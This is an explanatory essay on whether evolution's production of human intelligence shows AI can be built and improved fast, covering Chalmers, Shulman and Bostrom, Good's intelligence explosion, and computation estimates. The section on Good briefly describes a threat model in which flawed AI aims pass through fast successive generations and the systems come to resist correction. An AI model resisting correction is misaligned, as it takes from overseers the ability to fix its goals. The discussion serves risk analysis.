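# Evolution as an argument that intelligence can be improved, and its limits as evidence for fast AI self-improvement

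## What evolution is said to show about intelligence

The evolutionary argument uses the history of life to draw conclusions about the prospects for artificial intelligence. Natural selection produced the human brain without foresight or a goal, so a physical process can make a mind. People who set out to make one on purpose might do it sooner than evolution did, and might make a better one. In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers summarizes the argument: evolution reached human-level intelligence without starting from any intelligence or forethought, so humans, who have some of both, should in principle get there much faster. In *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (2012), Shulman and Bostrom find the same idea in several decades of writing by philosophers and technologists and, like Chalmers, break it into numbered premises.

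Evolution produced human intelligence. From this, some people conclude only that physics allows a thinking machine, while others conclude that such a machine, once built, would soon redesign itself to far exceed human ability.

### Selection without a plan

Natural selection is the process by which inherited traits become more common when their bearers leave more offspring. Textbook summaries list only three or four conditions for it, and their core, according to Godfrey-Smith (2007) in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, is variation, heredity and differences in fitness (the number of offspring an organism can expect to leave).

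Wolves, an example also used in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection*, differ in leg length, and pups tend to take after their parents. If longer-legged wolves catch some prey that would just have escaped the others, they eat better and raise more pups, so the next generation has slightly longer legs on average. As this repeats over thousands of generations, the small changes add up, at a rate that depends on the size of the population and of the advantage.

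Nobody plans any step of this. New variants come from mutations, which are changes in DNA that arise whether or not they would help. Selection would also work if variation were biased toward useful traits, but in general mutation isn't. Traits also don't spread because they will be useful later. A mutation that harms its bearer now will usually disappear, even if it would have been the first step toward something valuable a thousand generations later. Shulman and Bostrom stress that intelligence, too, was not a goal of evolution. Cleverness spreads only where it helps animals reproduce enough to outweigh its drawbacks. A bigger brain burns more energy, and a cleverer animal may take longer to grow up.

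Robert Brandon, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2008), calls Darwin's theory the only scientific alternative to the "argument from design", which holds that organs as well fitted to their work as the eye must have had a designer. The evolutionary argument about AI builds on Darwin's theory, holding that if evolution produced the eye and the brain without a designer, a designer should be able to do similar work more easily.

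In this debate, "intelligence" means the capacity to solve a wide range of problems, including research problems, since designing AI systems is a kind of research. Shulman, in *What can evolution tell us about the feasibility of artificial intelligence?*, sets the threshold at systems that can learn almost any task humans can, including scientific, economic and military ones. Chalmers defines intelligence by outward behaviour, leaving aside whether the machine is conscious. Some researchers doubt that intelligence is a single quantity. Chalmers replies that the argument could also use a narrower ability, such as programming skill, provided that systems with more of it are better at creating systems with still more.

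### Birds and flying machines

The evolutionary argument is an existence argument, which shows that something is possible by pointing to an example of it. Humans are made of matter and can think, so matter can think, however many attempts to build a thinking machine fail. But a single example provides little information about anything else, such as the resources needed to make the thing, how long the work takes, or whether a builder with different materials could do it at all.

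The best-known illustration comes from Hans Moravec, a roboticist then at Stanford. In *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* (1976), he wrote that birds, bats and insects showed heavier-than-air flight was possible long before people achieved it, and that people then needed only a few decades to far surpass the animals. He thought the same would happen with intelligence. His general principle was that if nature has evolved something, designing an equally good one "is not an impossibly difficult task".

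In 1903, however, after Samuel Langley's much-publicised flying machine had failed, the American astronomer Simon Newcomb argued in an essay that "the example of the bird does not prove that man can fly" (reprinted in *Side-lights on Astronomy and Kindred Fields*, 1906). He reasoned that a bird has its own brain and nerves, while a flying machine must carry a pilot, about 150 pounds of dead weight, which is more than any flying bird weighs.

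Newcomb's deeper worry was a law of scaling. If an engineer doubles every dimension of a machine without changing its design, its weight goes up eightfold (the cube of two) while its wing area goes up only fourfold (the square of two). In general, for a machine of length *L*,

$$\frac{\text{weight}}{\text{wing area}} \propto \frac{L^3}{L^2} = L,$$

so each square foot of wing has more to lift as the machine grows. Newcomb concluded that human flight would have to wait for a great discovery, perhaps a material a hundred times as strong as steel. The Wright brothers flew before the year was out, in a machine of wood and cloth with a petrol engine. Newcomb's forecast was badly wrong, but the sentence about the bird was right. A sparrow is consistent with a world in which nothing large enough to carry a person can fly, and it took engineering to find out that ours is a different world.

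The *New York Times* drew an even worse forecast from the same animal. Its editorial of October 9, 1903 (quoted in Funnell, 2025, *The New York Times Said Machines Wouldn't Fly For A Million Years*) supposed that a bird with rudimentary wings might need a thousand years to become a good flier, and a bird with no wings ten thousand. It concluded that mathematicians and mechanics might need one million to ten million years to produce a working machine. The Wrights flew sixty-nine days later. The existence of birds is compatible both with this forecast, which was based on how long nature had taken, and with that of another observer, who looked at natural flight and expected success soon.

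To choose between them, a forecaster needs some other quantity to watch. *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI*, from the Center on Long-Term Risk, imagines a sceptic about flight who objects that evolution took billions of generations, each of billions of individuals, to make birds, and asks why engineers should do it quickly. An opposing forecaster expects aircraft at around the time when engines match bird muscle in power for their weight. The historical data on engines favour the second forecaster, who uses birds only as a benchmark for muscle power and gets the date from the progress of engines.

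Moravec reasoned in much the same way about AI. He held that with enough power even a shingle will fly, and he estimated that the computers of the day were a hundred thousand to a million times too slow to match the human nervous system at tasks such as seeing. He thought electronics could close the gap in ten years, and that machines might equal humans by the following decade. His confidence that this was possible came from animals, and his date, which turned out to be far too early, came from the trend in electronics. An early reader had already questioned the link between the two. *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976), a file in the computer directory of the AI pioneer John McCarthy, says that existing ideas might not produce human-level intelligence even with a billion times the processing power, so what was missing may have been understanding.

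### Four claims from one fact

Moravec's paper also shows how easily a writer can move from one conclusion to a stronger one. Within a few pages he goes from the existence of intelligent animals to the claim that people can design their equals, then that physics allows far smaller and more efficient versions of ourselves, and then to computer systems whose gains "would improve the very systems being used, causing more speedup". Each of these may be true, but they are different claims: that intelligence is *possible* in a physical system, that engineers can *build* it, that they can *improve* it beyond the human level, and that it can then improve itself *fast*.

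If brains are physical systems that arose by ordinary physical processes, the existence of people shows that such processes can produce intelligence. A few philosophers would reject that assumption. A dualist who holds that a nonphysical mind helps steer the brain can agree that humans evolved and still deny that a machine could do what humans do. Chalmers guards against this objection by including in his premise that evolution worked "mechanically and nonmiraculously".

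For intelligence to be buildable, people must also be able to find a design and build it with materials and knowledge within their reach. In the case of Newcomb's pilot, flight existed in nature, but that did not settle whether engineers could make a version that served their purposes. Evolution may have needed an enormous amount of luck, or a history too long and complicated for anyone to repeat. Moravec later answered in *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind* (2000) that natural intelligence evolved in small steps through a chain of working organisms, and that engineers can follow a similar path using the history of animal nervous systems as a guide. That answer depends on what the path was like, which cannot be inferred from the existence of intelligence alone. Timing also matters. Shulman notes that AI arriving around the year 3000 would be of mostly theoretical interest today.

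If engineers build a human-level intelligence, whether they can go on to build a better one depends on the method they used. Chalmers gives the example of having children, which reliably produces human-level intelligence but wouldn't produce geniuses if people got better at it. Brain emulation, the detailed simulation of a particular human brain on a computer, has a similar limitation, because past a certain point making the copy more faithful doesn't make it more intelligent. The claim that human-level intelligence can be improved, and not just built, therefore assumes both that higher intelligence is possible and that the builders' method can reach it.

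Flight offers no precedent for fast self-improvement. Aircraft became faster than any bird within a few decades, but people designed each new model, and a faster aeroplane was no better than a slow one at designing its successor. A sufficiently capable AI system would be different because it could design AI. Even then, progress could stall if the gains shrank. Chalmers, considering how this might happen, describes a case in which a 10 percent increase in intelligence leads to a 5 percent increase in the next generation, then 2.5 percent, and so on. Every generation would be more intelligent than the last, but intelligence would level off about 21 percent above where it started. A rapid climb needs gains that hold up from one generation to the next and a short enough time between generations, and human evolution alone is not evidence for either.

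### Good's intelligence explosion

The idea of a machine that improves on itself is older than Moravec's paper. The British statistician I. J. Good reached it partly by thinking about evolution. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) observed that a baby is the product of billions of years of evolution, only about a million of them in human form. He inferred that most of the work lay in the earlier stages, and that the main problem was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. A machine equal to a baby would then cost many times more but would probably be within reach, and a small percentage more would be enough for "the baby Newton and better". People could educate this machine, teach it how it was made, and ask it to design a larger and more economical one. Good expected explosive progress in science at that point, which he guessed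 would come in 1978.

Three years later he put the idea in the form people still quote. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Since designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines. Good argued that this would lead to an "intelligence explosion" that would leave human intelligence far behind. Later writers call the mechanism recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system helps to make a better system, which then helps to make a still better one. Good added that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

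Good was mostly hopeful, and his paper opens by stating that human survival depends on building such a machine early. Chalmers lists both possible benefits, such as cures for all known diseases and an end to poverty, and dangers, such as an arms race of warring machines and the end of the human race. The speed of the process strongly affects which of these outcomes people would get, which is why people concerned with catastrophic risk care so much about the claim that intelligence would improve itself fast. If each generation of AI systems takes years to produce, its makers have time to test it, notice if it pursues something they did not intend, and correct it before they use it to build the next. But if the machines do the designing and a generation takes weeks, a fault in one system's aims could pass into several successors before anybody finds it, and by then the systems might be able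 to resist correction.

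## From evolved intelligence to built intelligence

The existence of people shows that a physical system can be intelligent. To get from there to the claim that engineers can build one, a writer needs further premises, and Chalmers tries to manage with two:

1. Evolution produced intelligence at the human level.
2. If evolution could produce it, people can produce AI before long.

He concludes that there will be AI before long, "absent defeaters". By AI he means artificial intelligence at least equal to an average human's, and by "before long" he means within centuries, which was cautious when many enthusiasts were predicting decades. Defeaters are events or decisions that stop people from using an ability they have, such as a nuclear war or a general agreement not to build AI.

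Chalmers uses the term "defeater" narrowly, because the argument could never be refuted if every failure to build AI counted as one. If people worked on AI for centuries in good conditions and failed because the problem was beyond them, the argument would have been wrong. He admits that a shortage of resources might or might not count as a defeater. With AI, the resource most likely to run short is computing power.

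Nearly all the difficulty lies in premise 2, which rests on the head start that human intelligence gives engineers over evolution. Chalmers admits that someone could resist it by arguing that evolution had outside help, great luck or a history too complex to duplicate. Adding the words "mechanically and nonmiraculously" to both premises means that people who believe in intervention or extraordinary luck have to reject premise 1 instead.

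This makes the argument tidier, but it moves the problem more than it solves it. Premise 1 was about as secure as anything in biology, but the new wording also rules out extraordinary luck, and nobody can infer that from the fact that humans exist. The worry about a complex history also remains, because a history can be entirely mechanical and free of unusual luck and still be far too long for anyone to repeat. Answering that worry requires knowing how much searching evolution did and how much less engineers would need to do.

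Chalmers doesn't give figures for either, and he describes the argument only as a prima facie case. In 2010 he thought the main obstacle was software, and that nobody had come close to finding the right algorithms. He said he would be surprised to see human-level AI within three decades, but he thought it more likely than not before 2100. He thought engineers might get there by emulating a brain, evolving a population of programs, or building a system that learns. The only route he doubted was writing an intelligent program by hand.

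The argument leaves the method open, so it can be criticized for treating several different processes as one. In natural selection, nobody chooses. A pigeon breeder chooses which birds reproduce, but the birds grow, feed themselves and behave in a real world without any work by the breeder. In simulated evolution, a computer copies and alters programs, scores them by a rule that a programmer wrote, and keeps the best. Success in the wild doesn't guarantee success on a computer, so inferring one from the other requires further argument.

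The differences between how wolves, pigeons and programs evolve matter only if the conclusion depends on copying evolution's method. Shulman and Bostrom distinguish two versions of the evolutionary argument. Their "argument from problem difficulty" uses evolution only as evidence of how hard it is to make an intelligent system, so the differences don't affect it. Their "argument from evolutionary algorithms" requires simulated selection to achieve what natural selection achieved, so the differences weaken it somewhat but don't defeat it. A population of programs can still meet the conditions for selection, which are variation, heredity and differences in fitness. But programmers don't automatically get a search on nature's scale or an environment that favors intelligence.

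### From "not hard for evolution" to "not extremely hard for engineers"

The argument from problem difficulty runs as follows:

1. Evolution produced human intelligence.
2. If it did, then human intelligence is "non-hard" for evolutionary processes to produce.
3. If it is non-hard for evolution, then human-level machine intelligence is not extremely difficult for engineers.
4. If it is not extremely difficult for engineers, they will probably produce it before too long.

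Shulman and Bostrom accept the first premise as well established and are willing to grant the last. The second premise is, in effect, that evolution didn't need extraordinary luck, and it raises a problem about what observers can infer from their own existence. If we assume for now that it is true, does the third premise follow?

One defense of the inference from evolved to built intelligence starts with every program that could run on affordable hardware. A very small fraction of these programs would be intelligent. If evolution found one without foresight, then either intelligent designs are less rare than they look, or a series of partly useful designs leads to them. A search can follow such a series by taking small steps and keeping the ones that help. Engineers search the same kind of space, so they should be able to find such a series too.

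But "non-hard" is a judgement relative to what evolution had to spend, and it had seas and continents full of animals for hundreds of millions of years. A problem can be non-hard for a planet and hopeless for a laboratory. Let *D* be the amount of search that evolution needed, *A* the factor by which engineers search more efficiently than evolution, and *R* the amount of search that engineers can afford. They succeed if

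$$\frac{D}{A} \le R.$$

Premise 3 is a claim about *D*, *A* and *R*, but the history of life provides evidence about *D* and almost none about *A* or *R*.

Shulman and Bostrom make the same point without the symbols. Someone might accept premise 3 out of optimism about human problem-solving, or about AI researchers in particular, but the evidence for that optimism has to come from outside the evolutionary argument. Otherwise the argument begs the question by assuming that engineers are good enough to build intelligence in order to prove that they will build it. They add that too much optimism makes the argument "otiose". If researchers can solve even problems that blind evolution would find extremely difficult, it doesn't matter whether evolution found intelligence easy. The facts about evolution therefore matter only to people who think engineers are considerably better than blind search,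 but not so much better that its results can be ignored.

One obvious source of outside evidence is how engineers' machines compare with what evolution produced. Aircraft overtook birds within decades, but no machine can do all three of the things a cow does when it runs on grass, heals its own cuts and makes more cows. Engineers tend to outdo nature when they can isolate one principle, such as lift, and exploit it with a simpler device than the animal's. They do much worse when they need a great many mechanisms to work together. The dispute was about which of these cases intelligence resembles, so the general record could not settle it.

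AI's record was discouraging when these papers came out. Chalmers concedes that every path to AI had proved surprisingly difficult, with one method after another leading to confident predictions and then disappointment. A reader who estimated *A* from that record alone would have chosen a low number. In 2012, Premise 3 had a good deal of intuitive appeal but little other support.

### The cost of running evolution again

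The argument from evolutionary algorithms keeps the first two premises above and replaces the others with the claim that computers will soon be fast enough to repeat, on a human timescale, all the relevant selection in our evolutionary past. If so, programmers can use a genetic algorithm (a program that mutates, scores and selects other programs) to find intelligence without having to understand the result. The argument therefore doesn't require a guess about how clever engineers are. In terms of the inequality, *A* can be as low as 1 if *R* is at least as large as *D*. Shulman and Bostrom try to estimate *D*.

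They first leave out what engineers would not need to reproduce. Computers run on electricity, so engineers don't need to reinvent the chemistry by which cells get their energy, although evolving it may have taken up a large share of the selection in Earth's history. If the important discoveries for AI are in nervous systems, the relevant period is less than a billion years. This also excludes most organisms, since about 5 × 10³⁰ bacteria and similar microbes are alive today but only about 10¹⁹ insects.

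An evolutionary algorithm uses little computation to make a new variant but a lot to evaluate it. Scoring a brain design plausibly requires simulating the brain as it develops, learns and acts, so Shulman and Bostrom count neurons rather than animals. They give every insect as many as a fruit fly, 10⁵. This is generous, because although a honeybee has nearly a million, most small insects may have only a few thousand. The insect total is 10²⁴ neurons, which they multiply by ten to include everything else with a nervous system, from tiny crustaceans to mammals, giving 10²⁵. Humans hardly affect the total, because before farming there were fewer than ten million of them, with fewer than 10¹⁸ neurons in all.

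The computation needed to simulate a neuron depends on how much detail matters, which nobody knows. A very simple model takes about 1,000 arithmetic operations per simulated second. The Hodgkin-Huxley model, which reproduces the electrical behaviour of a real nerve cell, takes 1.2 million. A model that also divides the cell into many compartments takes a thousand to ten thousand times more than that, up to roughly 10¹⁰. A model that treats groups of neurons together could take a hundred to a thousand times fewer operations than the simple one, or as few as about one per neuron per second.

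Finally, they want a billion years of evolution to run in one year, so the simulation must go a billion (10⁹) times faster than life. Multiplying gives

$$10^{25} \times 10^{9} \times (1 \text{ to } 10^{10}) = 10^{34} \text{ to } 10^{44}$$

operations per second. Shulman and Bostrom report 10³¹ to 10⁴⁴. Their upper figure agrees with their inputs, but the lower one is a thousand times too small. To reach 10³¹, each neuron would have to cost a thousandth of an operation per second, or one operation about every seventeen minutes.

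The slip makes some difference to their conclusion. Shulman and Bostrom judged that even another century of progress at the recent pace would not provide enough computing power. The fastest supercomputer of the time, Japan's K computer, managed 10¹⁶ operations per second, and ordinary computers had recently been getting ten times more powerful every 6.7 years. At that pace, computers would take about 100 years to reach the printed figure of 10³¹, so the conclusion only just holds, but they would take about 120 years to reach the corrected figure of 10³⁴, which leaves a margin of two decades.

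These are rates, and a training run has a total. A year contains about 3.15 × 10⁷ seconds, so replaying evolution would take roughly 3 × 10⁴¹ operations with the cheapest neurons and 3 × 10⁵¹ with the most expensive. The total stays the same if the programmers are patient and spread the work over a century. (In the usual abbreviations, FLOPS is a rate, floating-point operations per second, and FLOP is a number of operations.)

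A programmer would not have to copy evolution's wastefulness, however, and Shulman and Bostrom expect that avoiding it would reduce the computation needed by many orders of magnitude (factors of ten). They don't know whether the reduction would be 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude. If it is 25, the smallest replay of evolution would take 3 × 10¹⁶ operations, which a laptop doing a trillion operations a second would finish in about eight hours. If it is 5, the same replay would take 3 × 10³⁶ operations, which would keep the K computer busy for about ten trillion years. This range is too wide to support a forecast in either direction.

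Counting neurons leaves out the computation needed to simulate bodies and a world for them to live in, which adds more uncertainty. Programs that learn to prove theorems or play simple games need hardly any world. But a sceptic could insist that general intelligence evolves only in something close to the real environment, and if that meant physical accuracy down to the smallest particles, no conceivable computer could run the simulation. Using physical robots would avoid the simulation, but they would have to live in real time, so repeating important stages of evolution might take millions of years. Shulman and Bostrom think the sceptic's demand is too strong, because an environment designed to reward abstract reasoning would probably produce it more efficiently than an imitation of nature would. That seems right, but it is again a claim about what good engineers could do, which the argument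 from evolutionary algorithms was supposed to avoid. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that without an estimate of how much computation engineers could save, one has to fall back on the argument from problem difficulty.

### Cotra's evolution anchor

Eight years later the same calculation became part of a well-known forecast. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, wrote a long report on when it would become affordable to train "transformative" AI, by which she meant software that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She used six quantities from biology as "anchors" for the computation required. The largest was the evolution anchor, the computation that every nervous system in our evolutionary past performed. Ahuja and Schmidt (2023), in *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, set out how she calculated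 it. Neurons have existed for about 10¹⁶ seconds. At any time about 10²¹ animals were alive, and the average one computed about as much as a nematode worm, 10⁴ operations per second. So

$$10^{16} \times 10^{21} \times 10^{4} = 10^{41}$$

operations in all.

This is very close to the corrected lower figure from Shulman and Bostrom. Cotra's animals together perform 10²⁵ operations per second, the same rate as 10²⁵ neurons performing one operation per second each. The totals still differ by a factor of three because a billion years is rounded down to 10¹⁶ seconds. The agreement is less impressive than it looks, because using Hodgkin-Huxley neurons would give a total about a million times higher. Ahuja and Schmidt complain that some of the ranges in Cotra's framework span many orders of magnitude and that the bounds are sometimes chosen arbitrarily.

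Cotra used the number more cautiously than someone making the argument from evolutionary algorithms would. She treated it as a soft upper bound, reasoning that human designs and training methods should be at least as efficient as natural selection, and gave it a weight of only 10 percent in her forecast. Accepting the bound only requires believing that *A* is at least 1, which is much easier than believing that *R* will soon reach 10⁴¹.

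Even so, some critics thought the anchor was too low and others thought it was too high. Ahuja and Schmidt collected their objections, with an estimate of the size of each where one existed. Nuño Sempere argued that Cotra had left out the computation needed to simulate the environment, but his estimate of it, from 5 × 10²⁷ to at least 4 × 10²⁹ operations, is negligible next to 10⁴¹. Simulating the whole Earth molecule by molecule would take about 10⁶⁰ operations. If evolution was lucky, the bound might have to rise by up to six orders of magnitude. Marius Hobbhahn thought the anchor deserved less weight, 3 percent, because evolutionary algorithms are so inefficient that engineers should be able to do far better.

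Ege Erdil instead started from the sunlight reaching the Earth. Landauer's principle, a limit from thermodynamics, sets a minimum energy for each operation a computer performs, so the total energy limits the total computation to about 10⁴⁵ operations. Ahuja and Schmidt replaced this theoretical minimum with the efficiency of the human body and got 2 × 10⁴⁰, slightly below Cotra's figure. They consider even this a conservative upper bound, since most of the sunlight reached things that compute less efficiently than people do.

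The objections concern different quantities. Ahuja and Schmidt distinguish what evolution needed from what people would need to produce intelligence by an evolution-like method with modern tools. The figure of 10⁶⁰ describes a particularly bad way for people to do this. Engineers trying to build intelligence would have no reason to simulate every molecule of seawater.

### What AI developers did instead

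AI developers never attempted such a replay. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the computing behind AI, estimates that the largest known training run of 2025 used about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, for Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI. In September 2025, forecasters in the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* (2025) still treated it as an open question whether anyone would reach 10²⁷ operations before June 2027.

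By the following autumn OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, had come close. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, relays a New York Times estimate that training OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra took nearly an octillion (10²⁷) calculations, about fifty million times as many as the company's first GPT model in 2018. The figure is plausible given the hardware. OpenAI's president said the training run was the company's first on more than 100,000 chips, according to PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest*. Each of 100,000 chips would have to sustain about 10¹⁵ operations per second to perform 10²⁷ in just under four months, which is realistic for that generation of chips.

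| Computation | Source | Total operations | Relative to GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replaying evolution, most detailed neurons | Shulman and Bostrom | 3 × 10⁵¹ | 3 × 10²⁴ |
| Replaying evolution, cheapest neurons | Shulman and Bostrom, corrected | 3 × 10⁴¹ | 3 × 10¹⁴ |
| Evolution anchor | Cotra | 10⁴¹ | 10¹⁴ |
| Sunlight at the efficiency of a human body | Ahuja and Schmidt | 2 × 10⁴⁰ | 2 × 10¹³ |
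| Training GPT-6 Astra (2026) | Parekh | about 10²⁷ | 1 |
| Training Grok 4 (2025) | Epoch AI | 5 × 10²⁶ | 0.5 |
| Training GPT-4 (2023) | Epoch AI | 2 × 10²⁵ | 0.02 |

The least demanding replay of evolution would thus take about 300 trillion times as much computation as training GPT-6 Astra did. Errors in the estimates for particular models hardly matter at this scale. When a developer publishes too little for a direct calculation, Epoch AI infers the computation from test scores, and in its checks that method was off by a factor of 2.2 on average. The figures also cover only the final training run, as Epoch AI points out in explaining why GPT-5 used less training computation than the earlier GPT-4.5. This is a larger omission, because developers also run many experiments. But even if the experiments behind GPT-6 Astra took a thousand times as much computation as the run itself, replaying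 evolution would still take about 300 billion times as much as the experiments and the run combined.

A replay of evolution isn't close, either. The largest data centre in Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* has the computing power of 1.5 million Nvidia H100 chips, or about 1.5 × 10²¹ operations per second in the low-precision arithmetic that AI uses. It would take about seven trillion years, some five hundred times the age of the universe, to perform the 3 × 10⁴¹ operations needed. The computation used to train leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, training runs would reach 3 × 10⁴¹ operations in a little over twenty years, but the growth can't last that long because much of it comes from spending. The cost of training has been rising by a factor of 3.5 a year, and after twenty more years of that a run would cost tens of billions of times what it does now. If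 spending stayed flat and only chip performance per dollar improved, at the recent 49 percent a year, reaching that total would take about 85 years.

Yet the systems that developers have trained with this comparatively tiny amount of computation are very capable. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 98 percent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, and 99.9 percent on ARC-AGI-3, which tests whether a system can work out the rules of unfamiliar games by playing them. The model has also helped solve long-standing open problems in mathematics. Shulman and Bostrom define human-level AI as matching or exceeding people in virtually all domains of interest, which a few tests can't show. But the claim that engineers can build intelligence no longer depends on an argument about animals for the wide range of intellectual work that such systems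 already do.

OpenAI credits the model partly to years of work on pre-training and reinforcement learning. Pre-training starts with a network of artificial neurons whose connections have random strengths. The network receives a passage of text, mostly written by people, and predicts the next word. A calculation then finds, for every connection at once, whether making it slightly stronger or weaker would have improved the prediction. The computer adjusts all the connections and moves to the next passage, repeating this over trillions of words. This is called training by gradient because the calculation gives the direction in which the error falls most steeply. In reinforcement learning, the model then attempts tasks, and the training strengthens whatever led to good results, such as a program that passes its tests.

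### Why success does not vindicate the inference

Evolution and AI developers were doing different jobs, so dividing 3 × 10⁴¹ by 10²⁷ doesn't show that engineers search 300 trillion times more efficiently than evolution. That ratio can't be used to set *A* or support premise 3. Evolution had to produce intelligence without an example to copy. Pre-training starts with a vast record of people's arguments, calculations and explanations, and trains a network to continue it. The record includes examples of arithmetic, grammar and the methods of science, so the network can learn them without having to invent them.

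A rough sum suggests how much there is to borrow. About a hundred billion people have ever lived. If each had 10¹¹ neurons and lived for thirty years, or 10⁹ seconds, then at one operation per neuron per second, the cheapest rate in the evolutionary estimates, human brains have performed

$$10^{11} \times 10^{11} \times 10^{9} = 10^{31}$$

operations. That is ten thousand times the computation in GPT-6 Astra's training. Most of that thinking left no trace in writing, of course. But if only one part in ten thousand of it went into discovering and writing down what is now in the training text, it equals the whole of the training run, and this leaves out the 10⁴¹ operations of evolution that produced the brains in the first place.

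Engineers always borrow from evolution, since their own brains evolved. Chalmers openly relies on this when he argues that people should be faster than evolution because they can use their intelligence. Using text is also fair if the question is whether people can build intelligent systems with materials within their reach. But success with text is poor evidence of how easily engineers could have found intelligence by searching for it from scratch.

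Chalmers's second premise also shows the difference. It has the form "if evolution produced intelligence, then people can produce AI". If people can produce AI, that sentence is true in the ordinary logical sense even if its two halves are unrelated, as it would be if it began "if bees make honey". But the argument was meant to give people in 2010 a reason to expect AI before they had seen it, so the first half had to make the second more likely. The success of AI shows that the second half is true, but not how much the first half supported it.

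Intelligent beings might arise on most planets with life, or on only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰. In either case, the beings who do appear can invent writing, fill libraries, build computers and train networks on the contents of the libraries. The training would not obviously work less well if such beings were rare, so people who see it succeed may learn little about how rare they are, and therefore little about whether intelligence is "non-hard" for evolution.

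The success of AI training may be some evidence about how easily intelligence can evolve. Shulman and Bostrom associate easy evolution with the existence of many simple, easily discovered algorithms for intelligence. Gradient-based training is a fairly simple algorithm that works surprisingly well, which makes it harder to believe that intelligence depends on an intricate trick that only a billion years of selection could find. Reinforcement learning adds to this evidence because it rewards a model for being right rather than for resembling human text, and a model that helps solve an open problem has gone beyond the text it learned from. But in systems like GPT-6 Astra, reinforcement learning builds on a network that pre-training has already filled with human knowledge. Even the leading systems that evolve programs use language models to propose the changes, so they draw on human knowledge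 too. How far the evidence goes depends on whether learning from other minds is difficult for the same reasons as evolving a mind from nothing, and success at learning from other minds can't settle that.

Forecasters had started to replace the biological estimates with direct evidence well before GPT-6 Astra. Ahuja and Schmidt wrote in 2023 that Cotra's report was already less informative than it had been two years earlier, because people could watch the abilities of AI systems grow and extrapolate from that.

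## Whether evolution succeeded only by luck

A planet where intelligence failed to evolve has nobody on it to notice. Every civilization will therefore find that intelligence evolved on its own planet, whether this happens on most planets with life or on only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰. This is an observation selection effect, a bias in evidence that arises because only some situations contain anyone to observe them. Shulman and Bostrom criticize earlier writers on the evolutionary argument for ignoring it. The argument depends on human intelligence having been "non-hard" for evolution to produce, and the fact that humans evolved isn't enough to establish that.

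Luck would also increase the computation needed to replay evolution. If only one planet in a million with life goes on to produce intelligence, a programmer would have to simulate about a million planets to get there reliably, which would raise the minimum from 3 × 10⁴¹ operations to 3 × 10⁴⁷. Such rarity might also mean that no series of partly useful designs leads to human-level intelligence, which would be a problem even for engineers who don't plan to imitate evolution.

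### What an observer can infer from existing

Philosophers disagree about whether people can learn anything from the fact that they exist. Shulman and Bostrom explain the two main positions with a thought experiment. God tosses a fair coin and creates ten people if it lands heads or a thousand if it lands tails. Each person is alone in a numbered room and knows how the experiment works. They ask how likely an occupant should think heads is, before and after she learns that her room is one of the first ten.

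The Self-Sampling Assumption (SSA) tells observers to reason as if they were a random sample from all the observers in their reference class, meaning the set of observers they count as relevantly like themselves. Before the occupant sees her number, she should think heads and tails equally likely, because everyone is in her position whichever way the coin fell. A low number changes this. After heads everyone has a low number, but after tails only 1 percent do, so

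$$P(\text{heads} \mid \text{room 1 to 10}) = \frac{0.5 \times 1}{0.5 \times 1 + 0.5 \times 0.01} = \frac{100}{101}.$$

The Self-Indication Assumption (SIA) adds that, given that you exist, you should favour hypotheses on which many observers exist, other things equal. Someone who accepts it multiplies the ordinary probability of each possible world by the number of observers there whose situation she can't distinguish from her own. Before the occupant sees her number, she therefore considers tails 100 times as likely as heads. Once she learns that the number is low, she considers the two equally likely, because ten people have low numbers in either case.

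The two assumptions lead to very different conclusions about evolution. Under SSA, with "evolved intelligent beings" as the reference class, every member finds that intelligence evolved on their planet, however rarely that happens. The observation is equally probable on both hypotheses, so it favours neither. Under SIA, easy evolution is more probable because it would put vastly more people in our position. Someone who starts out undecided should conclude that it is 10¹⁰⁰⁰ times as likely as the extreme version of hard evolution. Shulman and Bostrom point out that even if the biological evidence favoured hard evolution by a trillion trillion to one, this person should still be willing to bet ten billion dollars against a cent that hard evolution is false.

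SIA doesn't favour the easiest possible evolution, though. Humans appeared when the Earth was about 4.5 billion years old, and if intelligence usually arose quickly, few civilizations would appear on a planet that old. There is also no sign of aliens, who might have settled the Earth before humans could evolve. These observations fit best with evolution that takes billions of years and succeeds fairly often, or with civilizations that are common but either can't travel between the stars or destroy themselves before they do.

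Philosophers have a reason unrelated to AI to want SIA. In the "doomsday argument," we infer from our early place in human history that there probably won't be many more people, much as an SSA user with a low room number infers that God probably made only ten. SIA cancels both inferences, but it has odd consequences. Someone who gives any positive probability to the hypothesis that the world contains infinitely many observers like us must become certain of it. SIA can also turn a small suspicion that we live in a computer simulation into near certainty, because simulated people with our experiences might greatly outnumber the originals. And it is strange to settle a question about biology with almost no biological evidence. Those who accept these consequences can dismiss the objection from luck, but anyone else needs evidence that also counts under SSA.

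### Clever animals outside the human line

Shulman and Bostrom use echolocation as an example of such evidence. Suppose we can't tell whether echolocation evolves on 1 percent or on all of the planets that have observers. Observers can exist without bats, so when we find bats on Earth, we should conclude that common echolocation is 100 times as likely as rare echolocation. The selection effect guarantees that whatever intelligence requires has happened at least once in our own history, but not that anything happened twice. Convergent evolution, the independent appearance of similar traits in separate lineages, is therefore evidence about how hard those traits are to evolve.

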